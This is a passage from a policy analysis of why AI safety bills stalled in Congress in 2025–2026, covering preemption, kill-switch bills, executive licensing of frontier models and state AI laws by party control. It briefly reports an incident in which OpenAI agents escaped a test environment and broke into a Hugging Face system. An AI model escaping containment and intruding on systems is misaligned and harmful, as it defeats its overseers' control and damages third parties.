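Republicans had a majority on Cruz's committee, so he could have held a markup without Democratic support. He waited for Democrats because a bill without them would have failed on the floor. Disagreement between the parties decided the outcome. They now agreed that there should be rules, but disagreed about how strong the rules should be and who would do the testing.

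Several other people could have stopped the bill later. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She told the Senate that she wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. In October she issued her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a proposal close to a vote. Trump had called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Even Tillis, who disputed the word "hoax", wanted the industry to work out its own rules first so that Congress could write some of them into law.

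Warnings from AI companies and a serious incident had made these weeks unusually favorable for a bill. In July OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in quickly led to new bills. Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down and would let federal officials order a shutdown. Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to identify and track AI agents. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their testing program.

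None of these bills got a floor vote before the election. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass by then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The Hugging Face break-in did much more to increase the number of bills than to advance them. If a frightening event can change what the pivotal legislators will accept, either this one was not frightening enough or Congress needed more than two months to react.

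### Kennedy's shutdown bill

In mid-September one AI safety proposal reached the Senate floor, but it died the same day. The AI Emergency Button Act, written by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. Companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy chose this narrow idea because he thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible," certainly before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too, as he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

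On September 16 Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, and another Republican, Rand Paul, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

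Paul's objection about scope had some merit, since a mandate covering "advanced" models has to define them, and the same model may run in a hospital and in a search engine. A committee could have drafted a tighter definition in markup, but unanimous consent skips the committee stage.

Paul is also a poor example of partisan obstruction. In 2025 he helped save state AI laws from a federal ban, and in 2026 he blocked a federal mandate on AI companies. Both positions fit his long-standing distrust of federal power. The main House and Senate proposals combined preemption with federal duties, which gives a senator with that view two reasons to vote no.

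About two weeks later, a Democrat also failed to pass a bill through the same procedure, or one much like it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill by Mark Warner of Virginia, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency. This suggests that Republicans objected to the AI bill itself, rather than to giving Warner any win. One objection does not show how a full vote would have gone in either case.

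### Which disagreements were decisive

| Proposal | Where it stopped | Who stopped it | Decisive disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Senate floor | Four Republicans with all the Democrats | Inside the Republican party |
| Preemption in the defense bill, December 2025 | Talks over the final text | Senate Democrats, helped by some Republicans | Between the parties |
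| Obernolte–Trahan bill, June to September 2026 | Before a House floor vote | Probably Republican leaders | Inside the Republican party |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Before a committee markup | Negotiators from both parties | Between the parties |
| Kennedy's shutdown bill, September 2026 | Request for unanimous consent | Rand Paul | Inside the Republican party |
| Warner's AI safety bill, by October 1, 2026 | Republican objection | A Republican senator | Unclear |

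The parties disagreed in every row, but their disagreement was decisive in only two of the five clear cases. The table may undercount its effect because it attributes a bill's failure to whoever stopped it first, even if others would have stopped it later. If Scalise had scheduled the Obernolte–Trahan bill, Senate Democrats might well have filibustered it over preemption, and the table would have counted partisan disagreement as decisive. The same bias hides the split among Democrats, which decided nothing in 2025 or 2026 because they controlled neither chamber, but they will control both in January.

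The House and Senate also disagreed, but this was not decisive. The House passed the moratorium and the Senate removed it because of the same division among Republicans. That division showed up in the Senate because opponents there could offer an amendment to strike the moratorium. In 2026 the House bill and the Senate draft differed widely on the power to block models, but neither passed, so the chambers never had to reconcile them.

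Committees also mattered, though less visibly. The proposals assigned AI oversight to different departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Trahan preferred Commerce, and the Lieu–Moran bill gave shutdown powers to Homeland Security. The choice of department strongly influences which committee handles a bill. In the Senate, a bill centered on Homeland Security would probably go to the Homeland Security committee, which Rand Paul chaired in 2025 and 2026. Sponsors can avoid a hostile chair by picking a different department, but they then lose whatever advantage made them choose the original one.

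The president did not veto an AI safety bill in these two years because none reached him. His opposition probably still mattered a great deal, since Republican leaders had little reason to spend scarce floor time on bills he had called unnecessary. Trump's support was not enough to pass preemption, which failed twice in six months even though his party controlled Congress. That fits Curry and Lee's finding that parties with unified control get nothing on more than two-fifths of their priorities. Unified government in 2025 and 2026 therefore delivered neither half of the bargain, which was to displace the state laws and add federal duties.

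### Hashim's forecast for 2027

On the morning after the midterms, Hashim made the boldest of the forecasts for divided government. He expects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill that goes beyond the FRONTIER Act by setting strict safety rules, overriding fewer state laws, and requiring developers to test their strongest models and get them approved. He bases this on five claims: Democrats will make AI a priority, their large majorities will let them avoid compromise, four Senate Republicans will join them, members will be less afraid of industry money, and Trump may sign the bill.

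There is good evidence that Democrats treat AI safety as a priority. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published on November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates for Senate leader that Democrats had a "two-year audition" on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He asked them to have a plan ready on the first day that included outside evaluation of models, and wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Chris Van Hollen, the challenger, answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability, Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. On December 4 the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) that Democrats were arguing AI's rapid growth demanded action.

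AI safety also competes with other AI issues for attention in Congress. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer named protection from the energy costs of data centers as one of his priorities. In early December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing about AI chips smuggled to China, and Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio was planning a single large bill on data centers. These subjects are easier to explain to voters than model evaluations, and some of them may reach the floor first.

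Hashim's argument about compromise is weaker. With a House majority of 260, Trahan needs no Republicans, and her plans have grown. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), she would push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and for clear liability when AI systems cause harm. Her bill with Obernolte had been far milder on testing. But a larger majority also brings more disagreement. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency, and Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence outright. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, talks about regulating AI while "fostering innovation". The House commission that turned down Trahan's draft has its own framework to promote.

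These Democrats agree that someone other than the developer should test the most capable models, but they have not agreed on who. Klobuchar wanted government experts, Trahan and Van Hollen want independent ones, and Hickenlooper wants a market of outside evaluators. Negotiations between the parties failed over the same question in September, and in 2027 the disagreement will be partly among Democrats.

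#### The dispute over a new committee

Democrats also disagree about which part of Congress should do the work. Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, along with stronger oversight by existing committees and quick action on bipartisan bills. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how to get guardrails in place quickly.

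A new committee could make an early bill less likely. Creating a select committee would take a Senate resolution, which opponents could filibuster, and a joint committee would also need the House to agree. Existing chairs rarely give up authority over bills, so a new committee might only investigate and recommend. Hickenlooper said as much when he described it as a complement to the others. Kennedy's answer to Paul in September, that one more study would slow Congress down, also applies to a new committee. Schumer's earlier effort produced no AI safety law. He held private forums on AI with executives and researchers in 2023, and a bipartisan group he led published a policy roadmap in 2024.

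A single committee would also have benefits. It could avoid the contest between departments that divided the bills of 2026, and it would give regular hearings on frontier safety to a Senate that had failed to hold one markup on the subject. Schumer won the leadership ballot, which PBS News' *Schumer and Van Hollen face off in secret vote* (2026) called the first contested race for the post in decades. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reported that on December 3 he announced a team that includes Warner, whose bill Republicans had blocked, and Sanders. Their inclusion shows how widely Democratic views range, even among the leaders who will decide what comes to the floor.

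#### Republican votes and industry money

Four Republican votes look attainable for some kind of bill. Hawley and Kennedy have both sponsored AI safety legislation, and Hashim expects the scale of the defeat to encourage others to break with Trump. But he is forecasting a particularly strong bill. Hawley's proposal is a federal testing program, which he described in September as adding "a little more process" to what the administration already does informally. Kennedy's bill leaves the companies in control of the off switch. Requiring government approval before a model's release would go much further than either senator's bill. The Senate draft shows that Thune and Cruz were at least willing to discuss such a power, but only together with preemption broader than most Democrats would accept.

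Hashim's point about money is less persuasive for Republican senators, because most of the Republicans safety groups supported also lost. Companies may have more influence through the policies they ask for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. If the largest developers already accept outside testing, Republicans can vote for it without seeming hostile to business. Companies are much less receptive to approval powers and liability.

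#### Trump's signature

According to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and three days after the vote he offered to work with states that wanted to get rich from AI. Hashim nonetheless thinks Trump hates losing and may now replace the people who advised him badly. Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation as they prepare for a possible Democratic president after 2028, and he expects the risks of AI to become harder to ignore.

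Trump might change his mind for those reasons, but there is no sign yet that he has. A pledge to veto everything is also harder to keep after an election than to make before one, because a president who signs nothing gets nothing from Congress for two years. His views on AI seem less fixed than his posts suggest. In June he signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of new models, and he talked about the government taking stakes in AI companies. Hashim himself says that nothing about Trump is certain.

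The forecast depends on this claim far more than on the others. If Trump vetoes the bill, its sponsors need eleven Senate Republicans instead of four. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that he would accept a strong bill and a 10 percent chance that Congress would override him. Even if Democrats were certain to pass the bill, its chance of becoming law would be at most 35 percent. Hashim seems to put the chance above 50 percent, which requires believing that Trump is fairly likely to give in.

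Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support for legislation to overcome the president, and that the odds of legislation are much higher than people think. Outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN caused alarm, but the administration said that they were unconnected and that an investigation had found no cyberattack. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, but the fall is weak evidence about the chances of a bill, because it came partly from fear that Congress would slow AI development and partly from doubts about the returns on the industry's huge spending.

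Mills also suggested attaching AI rules to bills that Congress must pass. That would make the rules harder for Trump to veto, but it fits badly with Hashim's timing, because Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more cautious than Hashim and forecasts that state laws will remain a patchwork but a federal standard will become possible.

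Preemption is also the only AI policy that Trump has repeatedly asked Congress for, so offering it is the most obvious way to get his signature. Hashim expects the bill to have less of it than the FRONTIER Act did. Narrower preemption would make the bill easier for the House commission and the safety groups to support, but harder for Trump to sign. Democrats will write the text from January, so they can decide how much preemption to offer him. But many of them refused three years of it in June 2026 while in the minority, and winning both chambers has given them more reason to hold out.

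## AI measures that do get through Congress, and what replaces the rest

Congress has enacted a few AI measures while its AI safety bills have failed. None is an AI safety law, but they show what kind of AI bill can pass. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has controlled the release of some frontier models without any new statute.

### How few AI bills pass

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin presented a dataset of 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. They sorted the bills into eight subjects, such as deepfakes and job security, and recorded each one's outcome. Eighty-nine, or 59 percent, stalled in committee, another 26 saw no action after introduction, and three passed, none of them on AI safety.

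The action rate, meaning the share of bills that Congress either passed or voted down, was 4.23 percent for AI bills and 6.25 percent for all bills. In a set of 150 bills, that is about six bills instead of nine. If AI bills were no different from other bills, a random set of 150 would have a rate this low about one time in six.

The figures are not quite consistent, however. The breakdown of outcomes covers only 146 bills. Just four of them passed or lost a vote, which would make the action rate 2.7 percent. A rate that low would occur by chance only about one time in 25, so whether AI bills do worse depends on which figure is right. The newest AI bills also still had 16 months to advance when the data ended, which makes the AI rate look too low.

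The totals depend heavily on the definition used. A broader definition gives 365 AI-related bills in the 2023–24 Congress alone, of which four (1.1 percent) passed. With so few successes, one more law would noticeably change either pass rate. Three passes out of 150 bills are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 0.4 to 5.7 percent.

### Whether extra sponsors hurt a bill

Khan and colleagues also tested whether 12 features of the bills predicted stalling: the eight subjects, the number of sponsors, the sponsor's party, the chamber, and whether the bill was bipartisan. Only the number of sponsors did, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). The researchers suggested that broader coalitions may produce more debate and slower movement.

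A p-value of 0.027 means that if sponsors made no difference, a pattern this strong would appear by chance less than three times in 100. But anyone who tests 12 features has 12 chances to be fooled. If the tests were independent, at least one would reach 0.027 about 28 percent of the time even if none of the features mattered. The Bonferroni correction, which Khan and colleagues said they used, deals with this by dividing the usual threshold by the number of tests:

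0.05 ÷ 12 = 0.0042

The p-value for the sponsor result is more than six times the corrected significance threshold. The reported p-values can't already include the correction, which multiplies each by 12. With the correction, most of the others would equal 1, the maximum, but they range from 0.17 to 0.83.

Part of the pattern may also come from separating bills that stalled in committee from bills that saw no action. Extra sponsors might win a bill some committee attention before it dies, which would move it from the second group to the first. If the model counted only the first group as stalled, bills with more sponsors would appear more likely to stall, even though they had got further.

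Only three bills passed, too few to show what makes a bill pass. The researchers trained their model on 80 percent of the bills and tested it on the other 30, and about half of random samples of 30 would include none of those three. Individual cases are more informative.

### One deepfake law and one stalled bill

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is the best-known AI measure to get through Congress. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

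*Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) traces the bill to October 2023, when two girls aged 14 and 15 learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them. One girl's mother contacted Ted Cruz's office, which drafted the bill. In December 2024, under divided government, its sponsors tried to attach it to a spending deal, but the deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Trump attacked it.

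Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025, and Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee. His staff won the support of Snapchat and Meta, partly because the bill didn't touch Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February. Melania Trump then campaigned for it, and a Cruz spokesperson credited her with getting it floor time in the House, where it passed 409–2 on April 28. Trump signed it on May 19.

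A bill that passes 409–2 has enough votes under either party's majority. The new majority mattered because it gave Cruz control of a committee's agenda. Under Biden, the deepfake bill with the best prospects had been the DEFIANCE Act, led by two Democrats, Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), victims could collect $150,000, or $250,000 in cases tied to assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate has passed the bill twice, most recently on January 13, 2026, by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. A single senator can block a unanimous consent request by objecting, as Rand Paul did to John Kennedy's shutdown bill. The DEFIANCE Act's passage therefore shows that no senator opposed it strongly enough to object,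 but not that all 100 supported it.

The House had still not voted on the bill by December 2, although it has nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties. Four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run in 2028, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez gave the same explanation in DeFrank (2026), *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*. All of them want the bill passed, so they have a reason to blame the leadership. But Jim Jordan, who chairs the responsible committee, called the bill very important without offering a timeline, and Laurel Lee, its lead Republican sponsor in the House, said she was increasingly concerned.

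If their account is right, the bill is a clear example of a party blocking something many of its members like so that a rival doesn't get the credit. Divided government would then help the bill. It dies when this Congress ends in January, but Democrats will control the House after that and have no reason to keep an Ocasio-Cortez bill off the floor. The Senate would have to pass it a third time, and Trump would have to accept it.

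### Provisions inside the defense bill

Counts of AI bills miss most of the AI law that Congress makes. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) found that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release had come through the annual defense bill. The 1,259-page act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 AI-related sections in it, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions.

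Some of these address the same issues as AI safety bills. One section creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of the thinking people do at work. The committee must forecast how AI will develop, propose ways to limit the risks, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Another section requires the Pentagon to build a framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028.

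Almost all the duties fall on the government. The main exception on safety is a section ordering security standards for AI systems, which companies will have to meet to win Pentagon contracts. The standards will cover threats such as insiders and data tampering, but even here Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

The provisions are weak in places. The AGI committee has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was April 1. The assessment requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a very capable model that only a small team uses. The final text does not define AGI, though an earlier version did. In an AI strategy issued a few weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth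 accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" in order to move faster, so the department may carry out the safety provisions halfheartedly.

These provisions can pass because they cost the industry little and avoid the jurisdiction disputes that slow stand-alone AI bills. The armed services committees, which write the bill every year, already have authority over the Pentagon. Preemption had neither advantage, and Democrats kept it out of the same act.

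The defense bill has become more partisan. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026 by only 216–212, largely on party lines. The Senate's 60-vote threshold still pushes negotiators to drop whatever the minority strongly opposes. From January, Democratic chairs will write the first drafts. They could build on the contractor standards by requiring any company that sells frontier models to the Pentagon to submit them to outside testing. This would be narrower than an AI safety law because it would exempt developers that sell nothing to the military, but it would be the first outside testing requirement for frontier models in federal law.

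### What sets a frontier safety duty apart

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Who has to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images published without consent | People who publish them, and platforms | Law, May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Sexual deepfakes | People who make or share them | Passed the Senate twice, no House vote |
| AI sections of the 2026 defense act | Risks from the military's own use of AI | Mostly the Pentagon | Law, December 2025 |
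| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophes that have not happened | The largest AI developers | No House vote |

The deepfake bills address a harm that victims can describe to a committee, while AI safety bills mainly address disasters nobody has experienced, so their supporters have to rely on expert predictions. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them an actual incident, but the victim was a company. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by trying to add language on containing AI systems to the act and pressing for a September markup.

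The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed easily because the companies that had to comply did not fight it, even though it requires platforms to run a removal service with a 48-hour deadline. It also gives federal prosecutors new crimes to charge, and twelve organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that it could suppress lawful speech. Sponsors of an AI safety bill may also be able to avoid industry opposition, since several large developers now accept outside testing. But their bill would have to settle preemption, an issue TAKE IT DOWN did not have to address.

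A list of successes can also mislead, because some bills that fail have the same features. The DEFIANCE Act addresses a narrow harm with sympathetic victims, and even OpenAI has endorsed it. In spring 2026, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* gave it a strong chance of becoming law, along with bills on copying people's voices and on AI companions for children. A clear victim may win a bill the support of most members, but party leaders can still refuse to hold a vote.

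TAKE IT DOWN had nearly every advantage and still took 19 months to become law after the girls learned about the images. An AI safety bill moving at the same speed after the Hugging Face break-in would reach the president in February 2028, about a year later than Shakeel Hashim's forecast of a strong law in the first months of 2027.

### When the president acts alone

Presidents can make some policy themselves when Congress is stuck, an idea known as substitution. William Howell developed a theory of such action in *Power Without Persuasion* (2003). A president can issue an order without anyone's agreement, and it stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress passes a law against it, which the president can veto. The supermajorities that make it hard for Congress to legislate also make it hard for Congress to undo the president's orders.

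The earlier 0-to-10 example shows how this could affect an AI bill. Current policy stood at 1, the president wanted 2, and Congress could pass a law at 5 over a veto because the 67th senator wanted 3. If the president first issues an order that moves policy to 3, the 67th senator has what they want and will not vote to override a veto of anything stronger. The president prefers 2 but gets 3 instead of 5, so even a president who dislikes regulation can benefit from imposing a little. The tactic works only if the senator believes the order will last, since the president could withdraw it once the bill is dead.

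Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is a good example of executive action substituting for legislation, because it came days after Republican leaders gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. The events of June 2026 fit less well, since Trump had not asked Congress for a law on testing frontier models and so had no blocked bill to replace.

That month he signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Just Security pointed out that the order explicitly did not create mandatory licensing, and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without authority from Congress.

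On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, against Anthropic's two most powerful models, including Claude Fable 5, which had been released to the public three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

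Groups on the left and right described the result in similar terms. The liberal Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it an involuntary preapproval system. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion in October. The government had thus stopped the release of a frontier model, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor Kennedy's bill would have given it the power to do.

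Divided government may not lead to more executive orders. Howell found that presidents issued fewer major orders when the other party controlled Congress, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that presidents use orders to replace legislation they cannot pass. A hostile majority can hold hearings and attach conditions to an agency's funding, and Democrats will be able to do both from January.

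### What these rules lack

The administration acted against Anthropic within days, much faster than Congress has ever acted on AI. But it reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it, so companies that want to follow the rules cannot read them. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this way of governing a "shadow AI policy". The FRONTIER Act would have given companies a definition of catastrophic risk and a revenue threshold to check themselves against.

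The administration was also using a power that Congress created for another purpose. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to making a developer publish a safety framework, report an accident or protect employees who raise concerns, which are the main duties in the state laws and the House bill. An order also cannot give an agency new money, so any testing program has to be funded from its agency's existing budget.

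Without published criteria, it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been fighting over military uses of Claude. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have let companies challenge such decisions in federal court, where the government would have had to defend its reasons.

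A new president can also revoke an order immediately. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and Trump revoked it as soon as he returned to office. The next president could drop the June 2026 system just as easily. Repealing a statute takes another statute, so the veto points that make an AI safety law hard to pass would also help protect it from repeal.

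## Party control and AI bills across the US states

States have enacted hundreds of AI laws under every kind of party control, while Congress has enacted a few. States therefore provide more evidence than Congress on whether divided government and polarization hinder AI safety legislation, but nearly all of their laws are general AI laws, so most of that evidence is indirect.

### The first wave of bills

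*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers bills from 2018 to August 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT's release. States considered 181 AI bills in that period and enacted 27, or 15 percent. The researchers also found 32 final-passage votes, in which legislators cast more than 1,700 individual votes.

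They measured partisan conflict on each vote with a party unity score. It starts from each party's margin, the percentage of its members voting yes minus the percentage voting no:

party unity score = |Democratic margin − Republican margin| ÷ 2

The score equals the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who vote for a bill. If 90 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans vote for it, the score is 20. If Republican support falls to 30 percent, the score rises to 60. A pure party-line vote scores 100.

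The article's footnote prints the formula differently, dropping the minus sign from a negative margin before comparing the parties. That version gives both example bills a score of 20 and a party-line vote a score of 0. It is probably a printing error, because Parinandi and colleagues treat high scores as a sign of conflict. If they had calculated the scores that way, the trend they report would mean little.

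AI votes began as less partisan than other votes, but by 2022 they were more partisan than average. Party unity also rose faster on AI bills than on other bills in a model that controlled for lasting differences between states and for divided government. Parinandi and colleagues did not offer a theory of the rise or claim to know its cause. The data include only 32 votes over four years, an average of eight a year, so two or three contested bills could change a year's average substantially.

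A change in the kinds of bills legislators voted on could also have produced the trend. Two coders sorted the bills into those that protected consumers, such as limits on facial recognition, and the rest, many of which promoted economic development. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for consumer protection bills (84 percent versus 99.8 percent). On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect. If later years brought more consumer protection bills, AI votes would have become more partisan on average even if no legislator's views had changed.

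The 84 percent figure also shows that the conflict was mild, at least on bills that reached a final vote. Leaders seldom schedule votes on bills they expect to fail, so a bill that one party strongly opposed could die in committee without affecting the scores.

### What predicted adoption

Parinandi and colleagues studied which states adopted AI laws, using one row of data for each state in each year from 2017. They scored a state 0 until the year it enacted its first AI law, scored that year 1, and dropped the state from later years. In a second version, they kept states in the data and allowed them to adopt more than once. They then estimated how 15 characteristics, including wealth, ideology and party control, were related to the chance of adoption.

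Unified Democratic control was associated with a higher chance of AI bill adoption, but only at p < 0.1, short of the usual 0.05 standard. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology, and Trump's share of the state's vote showed no effect. Higher unemployment and higher inflation were both associated with less adoption. Unified Democratic control had no detectable effect on whether legislators introduced AI bills.

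Later authors have cited the party control result as null, which it appears to be by the usual standard. Parinandi reads it differently, and told Grossmann (2025) in *Making AI policy* that states with unified Democratic governments had a "proclivity" to adopt AI policy. Parinandi also called the study already dated.

The model has too little data to settle the matter. It includes 15 characteristics and has fewer than two enacted laws for each, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. Its variables also overlap. Every state under unified Democratic control has a Democratic governor, and most have liberal legislatures and low Trump votes, so the effects of these four variables are hard to separate. The null result for governors is therefore weak evidence that governors don't matter.

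Parinandi and colleagues tried to include in their model whether one party controlled both chambers of the legislature, but had to drop the variable because it predicted adoption perfectly. Apparently no state with a split legislature adopted an AI law. This is weak support for the claim about divided government, because very few states had split legislatures in those years and the pattern could easily have arisen by chance.

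The economic findings have a similar problem. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared voters would blame them for backing a technology that threatened jobs. But their inflation measure is a single national figure for each year. Unemployment peaked in spring 2020, when the pandemic made many legislatures suspend their sessions. Legislators may have passed fewer AI laws that year because they met less.

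### Newer counts by party control

The number of state AI bills has grown much faster than the number of laws. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking firm MultiState, counted 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025. The share that passed fell from about 16 to 12 percent.

In 2025, Republican AI bills were about twice as likely to become law as Democratic ones. Democrats introduced more than 75 percent of the bills counted by Gluck and colleagues, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of those that governors signed. The Republican share of new laws had been closer to three-quarters earlier in the year, before California enacted a large batch.

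Republican bills often limited companies' liability or covered the government's own use of AI. Such bills are easier to pass than ones that impose duties on industry, so Republican legislatures do not necessarily regulate AI more readily. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* reports that New York, a Democratic state, led in introducing bills on transparency and labeling but enacted little.

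Brennen found that 61 percent of Republican trifectas and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted at least one AI law in 2026 by July 1. Republicans then had 23 trifectas and Democrats 16, so these shares come to 14 and 11 states. Brennen counted 29 states with new AI laws in all, so the other four were among the 11 states with divided governments.

Legislative calendars explain part of the difference. Texas, Montana and North Dakota, all Republican trifectas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and neither does Nevada, which is divided. Without those four states, the gap between the parties disappears.

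| Party control in 2026 | States | States with a new AI law by July 1 | Share of all states | Share of states with a regular session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic trifecta | 16 | 11 | 69% | 69% |
| Republican trifecta | 23 | 14 | 61% | 70% |
| Divided government | 11 | 4 | 36% | 40% |

Divided states looked slower to act, which fits the claim. But if party control made no difference, four or fewer of the ten divided states would still be on the list by chance about one time in eleven. On July 1, legislatures were still meeting in ten of the states without a new law. Legislatures in divided states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania meet for most of the year, so the number of divided states on the list may have risen since.

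The pattern is much sharper for AI safety laws alone. By October 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three were Democratic trifectas. Three states picked at random would all be Democratic trifectas only about 3 percent of the time. Thirteen other Democratic trifectas had not passed such a law, so unified Democratic control has helped at most some of the time.

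#### Has partisanship kept growing?

The rise in party conflict that Parinandi and colleagues found has not continued steadily. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) described "deepening partisanship" that year and expected the divide to widen. They also reported that all of the dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination had failed.

By July 2026 Brennen saw the parties converging on narrower subjects. Two Democratic states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and six Democratic and eight Republican trifectas did so in 2026, although Republican bills tended to require stricter age checks. Iowa and Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI. Bills with sponsors from both parties made up 32 percent of the total in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026. The parties were often passing similar laws in different states, with little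 sign of more cooperation within any one state. That kind of agreement does little to help a safety bill pass a divided legislature, where members of both parties have to vote for the same text.

### Virginia before and after unified control

Virginia comes closest to a controlled experiment, because it went from divided to unified government between two legislative sessions while its wealth, industries and legislative staff changed little.

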